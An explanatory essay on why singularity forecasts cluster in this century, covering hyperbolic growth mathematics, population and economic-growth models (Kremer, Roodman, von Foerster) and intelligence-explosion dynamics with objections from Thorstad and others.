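# Why Singularity Forecasts Fall Within This Century, and Whether Anything Can Be Predicted Beyond One

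## What "singularity" means, and the two claims made about it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future change so large that human life afterwards would have little in common with life before. In most versions, machines more intelligent than people bring it about. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, introduced the term in 1983. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Many others have tried to date the change, and a large share of their dates fall in the 21st century. Their methods seem very different. Some forecasters fitted curves to world population or economic output, some lined up milestones in evolution and history, and others extrapolated progress in computing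 and artificial intelligence (AI). Several also claim that nobody can reliably predict anything about what comes afterwards.

"Singularity" is a confusing term because writers use it both for the event and for several theories about the event. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings and notes that even Vinge mixed several of them. *Transition* is a neutral word for the radical change itself, whatever form it takes. That leaves four uses of "singularity" to distinguish: a point where a mathematical function has no finite value, steadily accelerating change, an intelligence explosion, and a limit on prediction.

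### A function with no finite value

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving as it does elsewhere, often because its value goes to infinity. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) gives the example of 1/(1 − t), which equals 1 at t = 0, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and has no value at t = 1. If t stands for time and the function for a quantity such as the number of people alive, the equation has a *singular date*, when the quantity goes to infinity.

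Fast growth does not always have such a date. Under *exponential growth*, a quantity grows at a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes equally long and the size always stays finite. Under *hyperbolic growth*, the percentage rate rises with size. In the simplest case, doubling the size doubles the percentage rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The table shows one series of each kind, both starting at size 1. The exponential series doubles every 100 years. The hyperbolic series takes 1,000 years to double the first time, then 500, then 250, and so on.

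| Doublings completed | Size | Years elapsed, exponential | Years elapsed, hyperbolic | Length of latest hyperbolic doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 years |
| 2 | 4 | 200 | 1,500 | 500 years |
| 3 | 8 | 300 | 1,750 | 250 years |
| 4 | 16 | 400 | 1,875 | 125 years |
| 5 | 32 | 500 | 1,937.5 | 62.5 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,000 | about 1,998 | about 2 years |
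| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,000 | just under 2,000 | about 17 hours |

The sum 1,000 + 500 + 250 + … approaches 2,000 but never passes it, because each doubling takes half of the remaining time. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 2,000 years, and year 2,000 is the singular date. The exponential series is 2^(t/100), and the hyperbolic one is 2,000/(2,000 − t).

The difference shows up very late. By year 1,000, the exponential series has grown about a thousandfold, while the hyperbolic one has doubled once. The exponential series stays ahead until roughly the last seventeen hours. It grows at about 0.7% a year throughout, while the hyperbolic rate is 0.05% at the start, 1% with a century to go and 10% with a decade to go. Someone observing only the first nine-tenths of the process would therefore see the hyperbolic series growing more slowly than the exponential one.

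The same arithmetic appears in arguments about AI. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who supposed that computing speed doubles for every two years of work by its designers, and that the designers are computers. The first doubling then takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and infinitely many doublings fit within four years. (Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete.) Chalmers expects physical limits to stop this before speed becomes infinite. Sandberg lists infinite progress among the meanings of "singularity" but adds that few people, if any, find it plausible. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, described a singularity as a place where some regularity fails, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite".

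A singular date in a fitted curve is thus a property of the equation, and people disagree about what it means. According to *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024), some authors take it as a warning that growth must soon slow down, while others take it as a sign of a coming technological shift. Intelligence also has no natural unit, unlike population or money. Walsh points out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Hyperbolic growth would keep its singular date on that scale, but we would still need to define what the scale measures.

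### Accelerating change

The earliest use of the word that later writers cite is in Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann*, an obituary of a fellow mathematician and friend of 25 years. Ulam recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The remark is a single sentence in a passage about von Neumann's conversations with friends. Ulam gives no date for the conversation or the singularity, does not mention intelligent machines, and leaves it unclear which of the two men supplied the phrase. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes as close as you like to every possible value, instead of simply going to infinity. Both men knew this meaning, but Ulam does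 not draw on it. Vinge took von Neumann to be thinking of normal progress, which seems right. The remark is about whether the present way of life can last, and Ulam does not discuss whether anyone can foresee what would replace it.

In the accelerating-change sense, technology helps people make more technology, so the pace of change increases. This requires no threshold or new kind of mind. Kurzweil is the best-known advocate. The term is awkward here because a purely exponential curve looks the same everywhere along its length, so no point on it deserves a special name. At most, "the singularity" marks the stretch where change becomes too fast for people to keep up with.

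### An intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later quotations often drop. Good expected the machine to change society "in an unimaginable way" and thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but no one did. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI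 Risk & Opportunity*, finds that Good had already described the same mechanism in 1959, and that the computer pioneer Alan Turing argued in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people.

Good's argument does not depend on a trend. Given one machine of the right kind, it would work as well after a century of stagnation as after a century of acceleration. It also does not specify how much each generation improves on the last. Walsh imagines a system whose every improvement is half the size of the previous one, which could improve forever without exceeding twice its starting intelligence. Good's premises are compatible with that outcome, but also with doublings that each take half as long as the last and so reach infinity by a fixed date.

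### A limit on prediction

Vinge originally used "singularity" to describe a limit on human understanding. In a January 1983 *Omni* column, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. Vinge called the change that would follow impenetrable, like "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", and expected people to lose all understanding of the world after it. The comparison comes from physics. A Long Now Foundation essay quotes Stephen Hawking saying that at the singularity inside a black hole "our ability to predict the future would break down". The corresponding idea for human affairs is a *prediction horizon*, a time beyond which forecasts are said to lose all reliability.

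The black hole metaphor can also describe a point of no return. A black hole's event horizon, the boundary around it, hides what is inside from anyone outside, and nothing that crosses it can come back. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) uses both features, but recent statements by company heads tend to use only the second. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes Elon Musk in February 2025 ("We are on the event horizon of the singularity") and Sam Altman of OpenAI four months later ("We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started"). These remarks make more sense as claims about irreversibility than about prediction, since someone past the horizon ought to be able to see what is there.

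### How the meanings come apart

Yudkowsky's short 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with AI risk, is still the clearest classification of ideas about the singularity. It divides them into three "schools", each with a modest core claim and a bolder "strong" claim.

- **Accelerating Change.** The core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that it follows smooth curves, so one can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.
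- **Event Horizon.** The core claim is that minds better than human ones will make the future stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that such a future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting a smarter mind takes a mind at least as smart.
- **Intelligence Explosion.** The core claim is Good's feedback loop. The strong claim is that the loop runs away rapidly and produces *superintelligence*, meaning minds vastly more capable than any human, before it meets physical limits.

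Yudkowsky calls the schools logically distinct. Their core claims support one another, but their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends today's hardware trend past the arrival of superhuman AI to predict what computers will do in 2099 contradicts both other schools. One holds that such forecasts are impossible, and the other expects progress to outpace the old trend.

One meaning can hold without the others. Human invention might keep accelerating for centuries without anyone building a machine that designs its successors. A single superhuman mind that never improved itself might still be impossible to predict. Sandberg describes a case with no acceleration, in which machine ability rises at a constant rate from a very low start while human ability stays the same, and the machines pass through the narrow human range in what looks like a sudden leap.

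Whether someone has forecast a singularity can depend on the definition. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) distinguishes a weak singularity, where machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, where machine intelligence goes to infinity in finite time. Walsh argued in 2016 that the singularity may never come, but in the same paper he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. Under the weak definition, he was forecasting a singularity around mid-century.

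*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* defines the singularity as a combination of acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. This may describe what many enthusiasts believe, but it makes it easy to mistake evidence for one part for evidence for all three. Sandberg warns against this mistake, arguing that historical growth data can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. A population curve is relevant to Good's argument only if some common feedback drives both population growth and the intelligence explosion he describes.

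### The two claims

The first claim is that **independent forecasts agree on this century because they track one real process.** It needs three premises:

1. The forecasts are independent, so that an error in one would not carry over to the others.
2. They agree, in the sense that they put the same event, or stages of one development, closer together than chance would.
3. A single underlying process explains the agreement better than anything about the forecasters does, such as a liking for dates within a lifetime.

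Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette came close to making this claim in a 2001 study of population, economic and financial data. They wrote, in a passage Sandberg quotes, that their data "all point to the existence of an end to the present era".

The second premise has an immediate problem, because the dates refer to different events. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues dated the moment when a curve fitted to world population reaches infinity. Good's date was for an ultraintelligent machine, and Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 was for greater-than-human intelligence. Kurzweil gives one date for human-level AI and a later one, around 2045, for the singularity itself. Other forecasters date *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, but define it in different ways. Sandberg's survey includes an equation for "mindsteps", or basic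 shifts in human thinking, that converges on 2053 from five data points, and a series of economic crises that converges on about 2080. Some writers define the singularity as the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, where progress is fastest and begins to slow. Such a writer and a follower of Good could name the same year but expect opposite things after it.

These may all be stages of one process, as a defender could argue. But until someone says what order the stages come in and how far apart they are, the clustering of dates within the same hundred years is weak evidence.

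The second claim is that **no reliable scenario extends past the transition.** A *scenario* is a described course of events that someone offers as possible, with or without a probability. The claim rests on two premises:

1. A reliable scenario has to rely on regularities that people know beforehand, such as a trend, the way humans behave, or the course of similar changes in the past.
2. The transition breaks every regularity that such a scenario would need.

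The word "every" is the most important part of the claim, and writers defend it on different grounds. Some point to the equation, which gives no values past its singular date. Vinge argues that minds beyond human understanding would be in charge. Others don't rely on a singularity at all and point to how badly people have forecast even ordinary decades. The claim also varies in strength. Yudkowsky words the strong version as "absolutely unpredictable". In his 2005 slides, Vinge says only that what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", which leaves room for vague but useful scenarios.

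The two claims are in some tension. The forecast dates depend on past regularities holding right up to the transition, while the limit on prediction assumes that they fail just after it. Both claims could be true, but anyone who holds both needs to explain why the regularities would fail at that point and no sooner.

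## The feedback that makes growth accelerate

Most forecasts drawn from population and economic output use some version of one equation, and so do most mathematical models of an intelligence explosion. Let N be the size of whatever is growing, such as the number of people alive, and let dN/dt be the amount it gains per year. Then

dN/dt = a·N^(1+b)

The constant a sets the pace, and b sets how strongly growth responds to size. Dividing by N gives the percentage growth rate, a·N^b. If b = 0, this rate stays at a, and growth is exponential. If b is above zero, the rate rises as N rises, and growth is hyperbolic.

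The singular date takes a short calculation. Moving everything that contains N to the left gives dN/N^(1+b) = a·dt. Adding up both sides from the starting size N0 to a later size N gives

1/N0^b − 1/N^b = a·b·t

As N grows without limit, 1/N^b shrinks to zero, so N reaches infinity after a time

t* = 1/(a·b·N0^b)

Since a·N0^b is the growth rate at the start, the time until the curve reaches infinity is 1 divided by the product of b and that rate. With b = 1 and growth of 2% a year, that is 50 years. World population has grown by at least 1% a year for most of the time since 1930, with growth peaking at about 2%. With b near 1, those rates leave between 50 and 100 years, so a curve fitted in the mid-twentieth century was likely to reach infinity in the twenty-first.

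Suppose a population starts at one billion, roughly the world's population in 1820, and grows at first by 0.5% a year. With N in billions, a is 0.005. The formula gives 1/(0.005 × 1 × 1) = 200 years if b = 1, and 400 years if b = 0.5.

| Years elapsed | b = 0 (billions) | b = 0.5 (billions) | b = 1 (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 150 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 4 |
| 190 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 20 |
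| 200 | 2.7 | 4 | no value |
| 300 | 4.5 | 16 | – |
| 390 | 7.0 | 1,600 | – |

A smaller b postpones the singular date but never removes it. What matters is whether anything in the world makes b positive.

### People, ideas and technology

The usual explanation starts with the fact that ideas are what economists call nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't stop anyone else from using it. Two farmers cannot use the same plough at once, but any number of them can use the same design for a plough. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, quotes Thomas Jefferson, "he who lights his taper at mine, receives light without darkening me". Inventing something takes the same work whether a thousand people use it or a billion. A larger population has more potential inventors, so everyone's technology improves faster, and for most of history better technology meant food for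 more people.

The economist Michael Kremer turned this into a model and tested it. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, made three assumptions:

1. People produce output by working a fixed amount of land with a given technology. Doubling the number of people less than doubles output, so income per person falls as population grows.
2. Population adjusts until income per person returns to a fixed level. Better technology therefore leads to more people and leaves them no richer. (This is the Malthusian assumption, after Thomas Malthus.)
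3. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to population.

Together, these make the growth rate of population proportional to population, which is the equation with b = 1. If land accounts for a third of output, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people. The prediction applies to the world rather than to single countries, because countries borrow technology from one another. In Kremer's example, Belgium is rich because it can use technology that people elsewhere invented.

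The third assumption may be too generous, since later inventions could be harder to make than earlier ones. Kremer also tried a version, based on work by the economist Charles Jones, in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. In that version b falls from 1 to about two-thirds, and the singularity still occurs, but later. It still occurs because the number of inventors grows faster than the number needed for each further percentage gain in technology, and arguments about AI depend on the same comparison.

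Kremer's main test compared population growth rates with population levels, using estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. Each additional billion people went with about 0.52 percentage points of extra annual growth, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model requires. If technology improved for reasons unrelated to population, the line should be flat. Three other sets of population estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82. When Kremer estimated b from the data instead of fixing it, the estimates fell between 0.9 and 1.4. The main slope is almost the same as the 0.005 in the worked case above, so the last column of that table stays fairly close to the actual population for a long time. It gives 2 billion people in 1920 and 4 billion in 1970, compared with actual figures of 1.8 and 3.7 billion.

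The early population figures are rough guesses from archaeology. Random errors in them should work against the model, though, because underestimating a population makes its later growth look too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly. A harder problem is that the test is much stronger evidence that growth sped up than of why it did. Kremer found that, for some settings, a variable that rises exponentially with time can explain the growth rates so well that population adds no explanatory power.

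A second test examines the cause more directly. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut several regions off from one another. These regions had similar technology but very different amounts of land, and so presumably very different populations. If people are the source of ideas, the larger regions should have developed better technology by the time Columbus reconnected them. Kremer fitted the model to the Old World and then calculated what it implied for the other regions.

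| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Model's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (tuned to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | – |

In 1500, the ranking of five regions by level of technology exactly matched their ranking by land area. Tasmanians lacked boomerangs and fire-making, which mainland Australians had, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. The rankings would match by chance once in 120 times. This is suggestive, but a bigger landmass also has more plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same order even if the number of inventors made no difference. The model also fits the quantities less well than the order. Its figure for the Americas is more than six times too low, and matching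 the Old World required a research productivity about six times higher than the one in the population data.

Kremer's full model also includes a way for this feedback to end. Population can only adjust so fast, so once technology improves quickly enough, people get richer. Richer families have fewer children, and population growth falls. This demographic transition broke the link from better technology to more people in the late twentieth century. Anyone who extends the old curve into the future therefore needs to replace that link with another.

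### The same feedback in economic output

Economic output might provide this feedback, because people can invest it in research. In Roodman's example, an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation it invests enough to add one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills is like adding a second copy of the economy, so output doubles. Doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input grows by four units, from 2 to 6. Tripling every input multiplies output by 3 × 3, from 4 to 36. One more round multiplies every input by 7 and takes output to 1,764.

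Output grows faster than exponentially because technology grows too. If technology stayed at one unit while everything else followed the same rule, output would go 1, 2, 4, 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

Robert Solow's growth model, the standard one since the 1950s, rules out explosive growth by assumption. People in the model can invest output in capital, but labour and technology grow at fixed rates set outside the model. Each addition to capital per worker raises output by less, so the economy settles at a steady growth rate determined by those fixed rates. This fitted the fairly stable growth of industrial countries over the previous century. It also avoided forecasts of unlimited output by a particular date. Solow joked that it is one thing to say a quantity will eventually pass any bound, and quite another to say "it will exceed any stated bound before Christmas". But the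 model implausibly assumes that a society's wealth has no effect on how fast it invents things. Paul Romer and others later dropped this assumption and let people in their models pay for research, an approach known as endogenous growth theory.

Roodman found that once output can feed into every input, the system has no stable path. Depending on the starting point, the inputs either explode in finite time or slowly decay towards zero, and under broadly plausible assumptions they explode. When the model included natural resources that the economy uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. Hyperbolic growth therefore comes out of textbook economics with one questionable assumption removed. But this argument only concerns the direction of the feedback, and does not show that the feedback is still strong enough to produce such growth today, when output no longer turns into more people.

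### Artificial researchers

AI could restore the link between income and research labour, since money can buy computers, and computers may be able to run artificial researchers. A company could then add researchers without waiting twenty years for children to grow up. Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion.

The philosopher Toby Ord sets out the standard model of this loop. In Ord (2026), *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, A stands for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour a given amount of computing power yields. L is the total amount of research labour, and progress follows

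dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of a researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With human researchers, L changes slowly, and progress in A cannot keep up even an exponential pace unless L grows. But if AI does the research, L equals the computing power C times the efficiency A. Substituting this gives

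dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

This is the equation from the start of the section, with b = λ − β. Even if computing power stays fixed, growth is hyperbolic whenever λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, doubling the efficiency raises the growth rate by 23%, so the next doubling takes less time. If β is 1 instead, each doubling lowers the growth rate by 13%, and progress slows.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) expresses the condition as a rate of return, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If that number is above one, each round of progress supplies more than enough research effort to produce the next. The paper also compares efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers, which makes the parallel with Kremer almost exact.

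I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from a machine that can design better machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows why it might not, since strong diminishing returns or a bottleneck anywhere in the feedback loop can stop it. But software is only one of several loops, because better AI can also design better chips and earn money to buy more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives judgement-based odds that each loop could sustain acceleration alone, at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) combines such loops in one model and finds that growth explodes if their joint strength exceeds the diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on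 recent trends, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

### Growth with and without a singular date

The accelerating growth described so far reaches infinity by a fixed date, but Ord shows that whether this happens depends on the form of the equation. If dA/dt equals A·log(A), for example, the percentage growth rate rises forever but A is finite at every date. Ord calls growth singular if it reaches infinity at a fixed date, and distinguishes it from growth that is merely super-exponential, meaning faster than any exponential.

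With smooth equations like these, the second kind occurs only in a narrow range of cases. It becomes the normal case once the model includes the time each round of the feedback loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. Someone has to design, train and test a new AI system before it can help to build the next one. If each round takes at least a month, only finitely many rounds fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite. Roodman's example series, 1, 4, 36, 1,764, grows very fast, but if a generation lasts 25 years it has no singular date.

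A singular date therefore requires the rounds to shrink quickly enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. This happens if each round takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's example, but not if the rounds take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, because their sum grows without limit. The size of each improvement hardly matters by comparison, since adding one unit per round is enough when the rounds shrink fast enough, and even huge improvements are not enough when they don't.

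Ord doubts that the rounds can shrink indefinitely. Changing the software tools around a model can take seconds, but a better training run takes months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. Growth would then probably accelerate while AI shortens the rounds, settle into a faster but steady exponential, and finally plateau. Even if AI made research only ten times faster, every year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

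It also means that we cannot tell from early measurements which kind of growth is under way. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% looks like the start of a hyperbola, but if the rate kept rising by 10 percentage points each month, the total would never reach infinity.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but asks why their intelligence should then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) beyond ours. In a model from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. Thorstad considers such claims extraordinary and the evidence for them thin. Chalmers, for instance, supported the idea that smarter designers build proportionately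 smarter machines by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. This single comparison comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and it equates skill at designing machines with intelligence.

Thorstad's best-known objection is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Chip makers kept up with Moore's law, doubling capacity about every two years, but their research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Artificial researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas are harder for any researcher to find.

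This is true, but it does not settle the matter, because β already represents it in the equation. The outcome depends on how fast the difficulty rises compared with the gains. Thorstad's own chip figures look rather favourable to an explosion. Effort rose eighteen-fold, or about four doublings, while chip capacity doubled about 21 times over the same 43 years. Each doubling of effort thus produced roughly five doublings of capacity, far above the one-for-one return that acceleration needs. This calculation is rough, because much of the extra effort was money for equipment, and faster chips are not the same as more researchers. The return could also drop later, and Thorstad and Ord agree that no measurement over a limited range can show that it will stay high.

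Another objection is that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites research that found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields. He invites opponents to name a measure of ability that grows exponentially.

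Ord offers an answer in his discussion of measurement, though he is not replying to Thorstad. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating is the same as exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether chess progress is linear or exponential therefore depends on the scale used. Ord also points to the length of the computer tasks that AI systems can complete, which has grown exponentially or faster in recent years. But this length could go to infinity while a system still lacked important abilities, such as creativity or learning from few examples. Thorstad is therefore right that a millionfold gain on some scale does not by itself imply vast power. The same is true of a gain in A in the standard model, which measures the supply of artificial labour but not how clever that labour is.

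Nobody in the debate seriously disputes Thorstad's point about physical limits. Transistors are already only about ten times the width of an atom, and energy and materials are finite. Growth will stop somewhere, but it is unclear whether it will stop soon after human level or far beyond it.

### Weak links

The bottleneck objection is the strongest because it applies even if ideas remain easy to find. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. Economists have since built detailed models of this.

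Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat the economy as a set of tasks that cannot easily replace one another. Output then depends mostly on the tasks in shortest supply, which they call weak links. If AI became infinitely productive at work that makes up a third of the economy, about the share that goes to people doing cognitive tasks, total output would rise by less than a fifth in their main setting. In a setting where tasks can replace one another more easily, it would more than triple.

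In the next version of the model, automation speeds up research, which in turn speeds up automation. If machines keep improving as they have in American business generally, growth reaches just 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If some do, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, about 0.5% a year.

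These figures come from a March 2026 draft that labels them preliminary, and they depend on an unreliable measurement. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate how many tasks machines took over in the past. If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, their lower figure for how much faster machines improve than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a Bayesian Investor blog post about a talk by Jones, puts their fastest scenario at 13% growth by 2040. The post predicts at least 30% instead, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes.

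*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also argues that AI could overcome both diminishing returns and tasks that resist automation, while calling the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The two sides disagree about whether it will, since both have models in which growth explodes once machines can do everything and models in which a few hard-to-automate tasks hold it back. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of choosing which matrix to invert, which people still do even though computers perform the inversion extremely fast. How long people will keep making that choice depends on progress in AI, which growth theory cannot predict.

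The objections weaken forecasts of a sudden intelligence explosion more than forecasts of faster research. Going from human level to near-infinite intelligence within months requires high returns, no serious bottleneck and ever-shorter rounds of improvement. Using AI to make research several times faster requires much less. That speedup could still bring a transition this century, but the equation would not give its date.

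### Forecasts that use a threshold instead

Many well-known forecasts do not need this feedback. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" holds that each generation of technology helps to build the next, so measures of technology such as computing power per dollar grow exponentially. This is also a feedback, but with b = 0 it is too weak to produce a singular date.

To get a date from such a curve, a forecaster has to add a threshold, such as the computing power of a human brain. The wait is the number of doublings needed to reach it, multiplied by the time each one takes. If computing power doubles every year, a threshold of a thousand times today's level is about ten years away, and one of a million times is about twenty. An error of a factor of a thousand in the threshold therefore shifts the date by only a decade. This makes the dates look robust, but it also means that very different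 ideas of what the transition requires will produce similar years.

Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on his choice of threshold. He picked the year in which the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing. A billionfold increase is about thirty doublings, so the same trend would have given a considerably earlier date if the threshold had been equality. Kurzweil has also argued that the rate of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially. That would be super-exponential growth in Ord's sense, but it would still not become infinite at a finite date, so the forecast year would still depend on the threshold.

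Forecasts of AGI that extend trends in computing power or test scores work the same way. They depend on the trend lasting until it reaches the chosen level, and they can be right even if AI never speeds up its own development. Some forecasters include that feedback, which gives an earlier date. Good's argument relies on the feedback only after the first ultraintelligent machine exists, so the argument cannot help predict when that machine will arrive.

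## Dates obtained from population, output and lists of milestones

A growth equation gives a date only once someone has estimated its constants from data. Forecasters have done this with population, with economic output and share prices, and with lists of great events that go back to the origin of life or earlier. Most attach an error range to the date. These ranges are hard to compare because each covers some sources of error and ignores others, and none allows for the equation being wrong.

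### World population and Friday the 13th

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, fitted a curve to the history of world population. Biologists normally expect growth to slow as a population gets crowded, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. The three argued that human growth might instead speed up as numbers rise, because people can communicate and form coalitions until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. They made the growth rate per person proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the population. This gives the equation dN/dt = a·N^(1+b) with b = 1/k, and they estimated k from the data.

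A literature search gave them 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the mid-twentieth century, which they checked for copies of one another. If τ is the number of years left until the singular date, the equation has the solution

N = K/τ^k

The best fit had k = 0.990 ± 0.009, K = 179 billion and a singular date of 2026.87 ± 5.5 years. The population estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve. Since k is almost 1, world population was roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until the singular date. The corresponding b is 1.01, close to the value of 1 that Kremer derived from a theory of invention three decades later.

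The doubling time follows from the solution. For N to double, τ^k has to halve, so τ has to fall to τ·2^(−1/k). The wait is the difference between the two:

τ − τ·2^(−1/k) = τ·(1 − 2^(−1/k))

With k = 0.99, the bracket is 0.504, so each doubling takes about half of the time remaining. With k = 1, it would take exactly half. In 1960, with 67 years left, the next doubling would have taken about 34 years and the one after it about 17. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, uses the formula to calculate later rates: a doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

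The range of 5.5 years measures how precisely the 24 estimates determine the date if the equation is right, not how far outside those two thousand years the equation holds. Von Foerster and colleagues playfully calculated how well Charlemagne or Napoleon could have predicted the date. They also ran the curve backwards, which put the first human about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. Their explanation, that the assumption about communication loses its meaning so far back, is reasonable, but the assumption could also fail in the future.

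The exact day was a joke, since an estimate with an error of five and a half years cannot identify a day. The decimal .87 puts the date in mid-November, and rounding to two decimals leaves a window of nearly four days, which included Friday the 13th, von Foerster's 115th birthday. Roodman calls the choice tongue in cheek, and Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, points out that the discussion in von Foerster's paper shows he did not expect a doomsday. The day passed quietly, and Reich (2026), in *Heute sollte die Welt untergehen*, marked it by checking the formula against United Nations figures.

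### Population and share prices

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, extended the idea to economic data. They used population data from the year 0 to 1998, estimates of world output for the same period, and several share indices, the longest of which was the Dow Jones traced back to 1790. They reported one singularity date for both population and the economy, 2052 ± 10, and took it to mark an abrupt change of regime.

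The individual fits varied much more than that. The first fits used a plain curve, A + B·τ^z, and later ones added cycles to it.

| Series | Singular date, plain curve | Singular date, with cycles |
|---|---|---|
| World population, 0–1998 | 2078 | 2056 (a second solution gave 2079) |
| Dow Jones index, 1790–2000 | 2068 | 2053 |
| Standard & Poor's index, 1871–2000 | 2067 | – |

Johansen and Sornette's plain fit to population gives a date half a century later than von Foerster's, although both fits cover roughly the same two thousand years. This is partly because the newer data included the slowdown after 1970, and partly because small errors in the data can move the date by decades. A steep curve that ends late looks much like a gentler one that ends early, because the percentage growth rate on these curves is the size of the exponent divided by the years left. In 1960, von Foerster's curve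 had an exponent of 0.99 and 67 years left, which makes 1.5% a year. The later curve had an exponent of 1.9 and 118 years left, which makes 1.6%. Johansen and Sornette acknowledged this problem, calling the location of the date from plain fits "still not very reliable".

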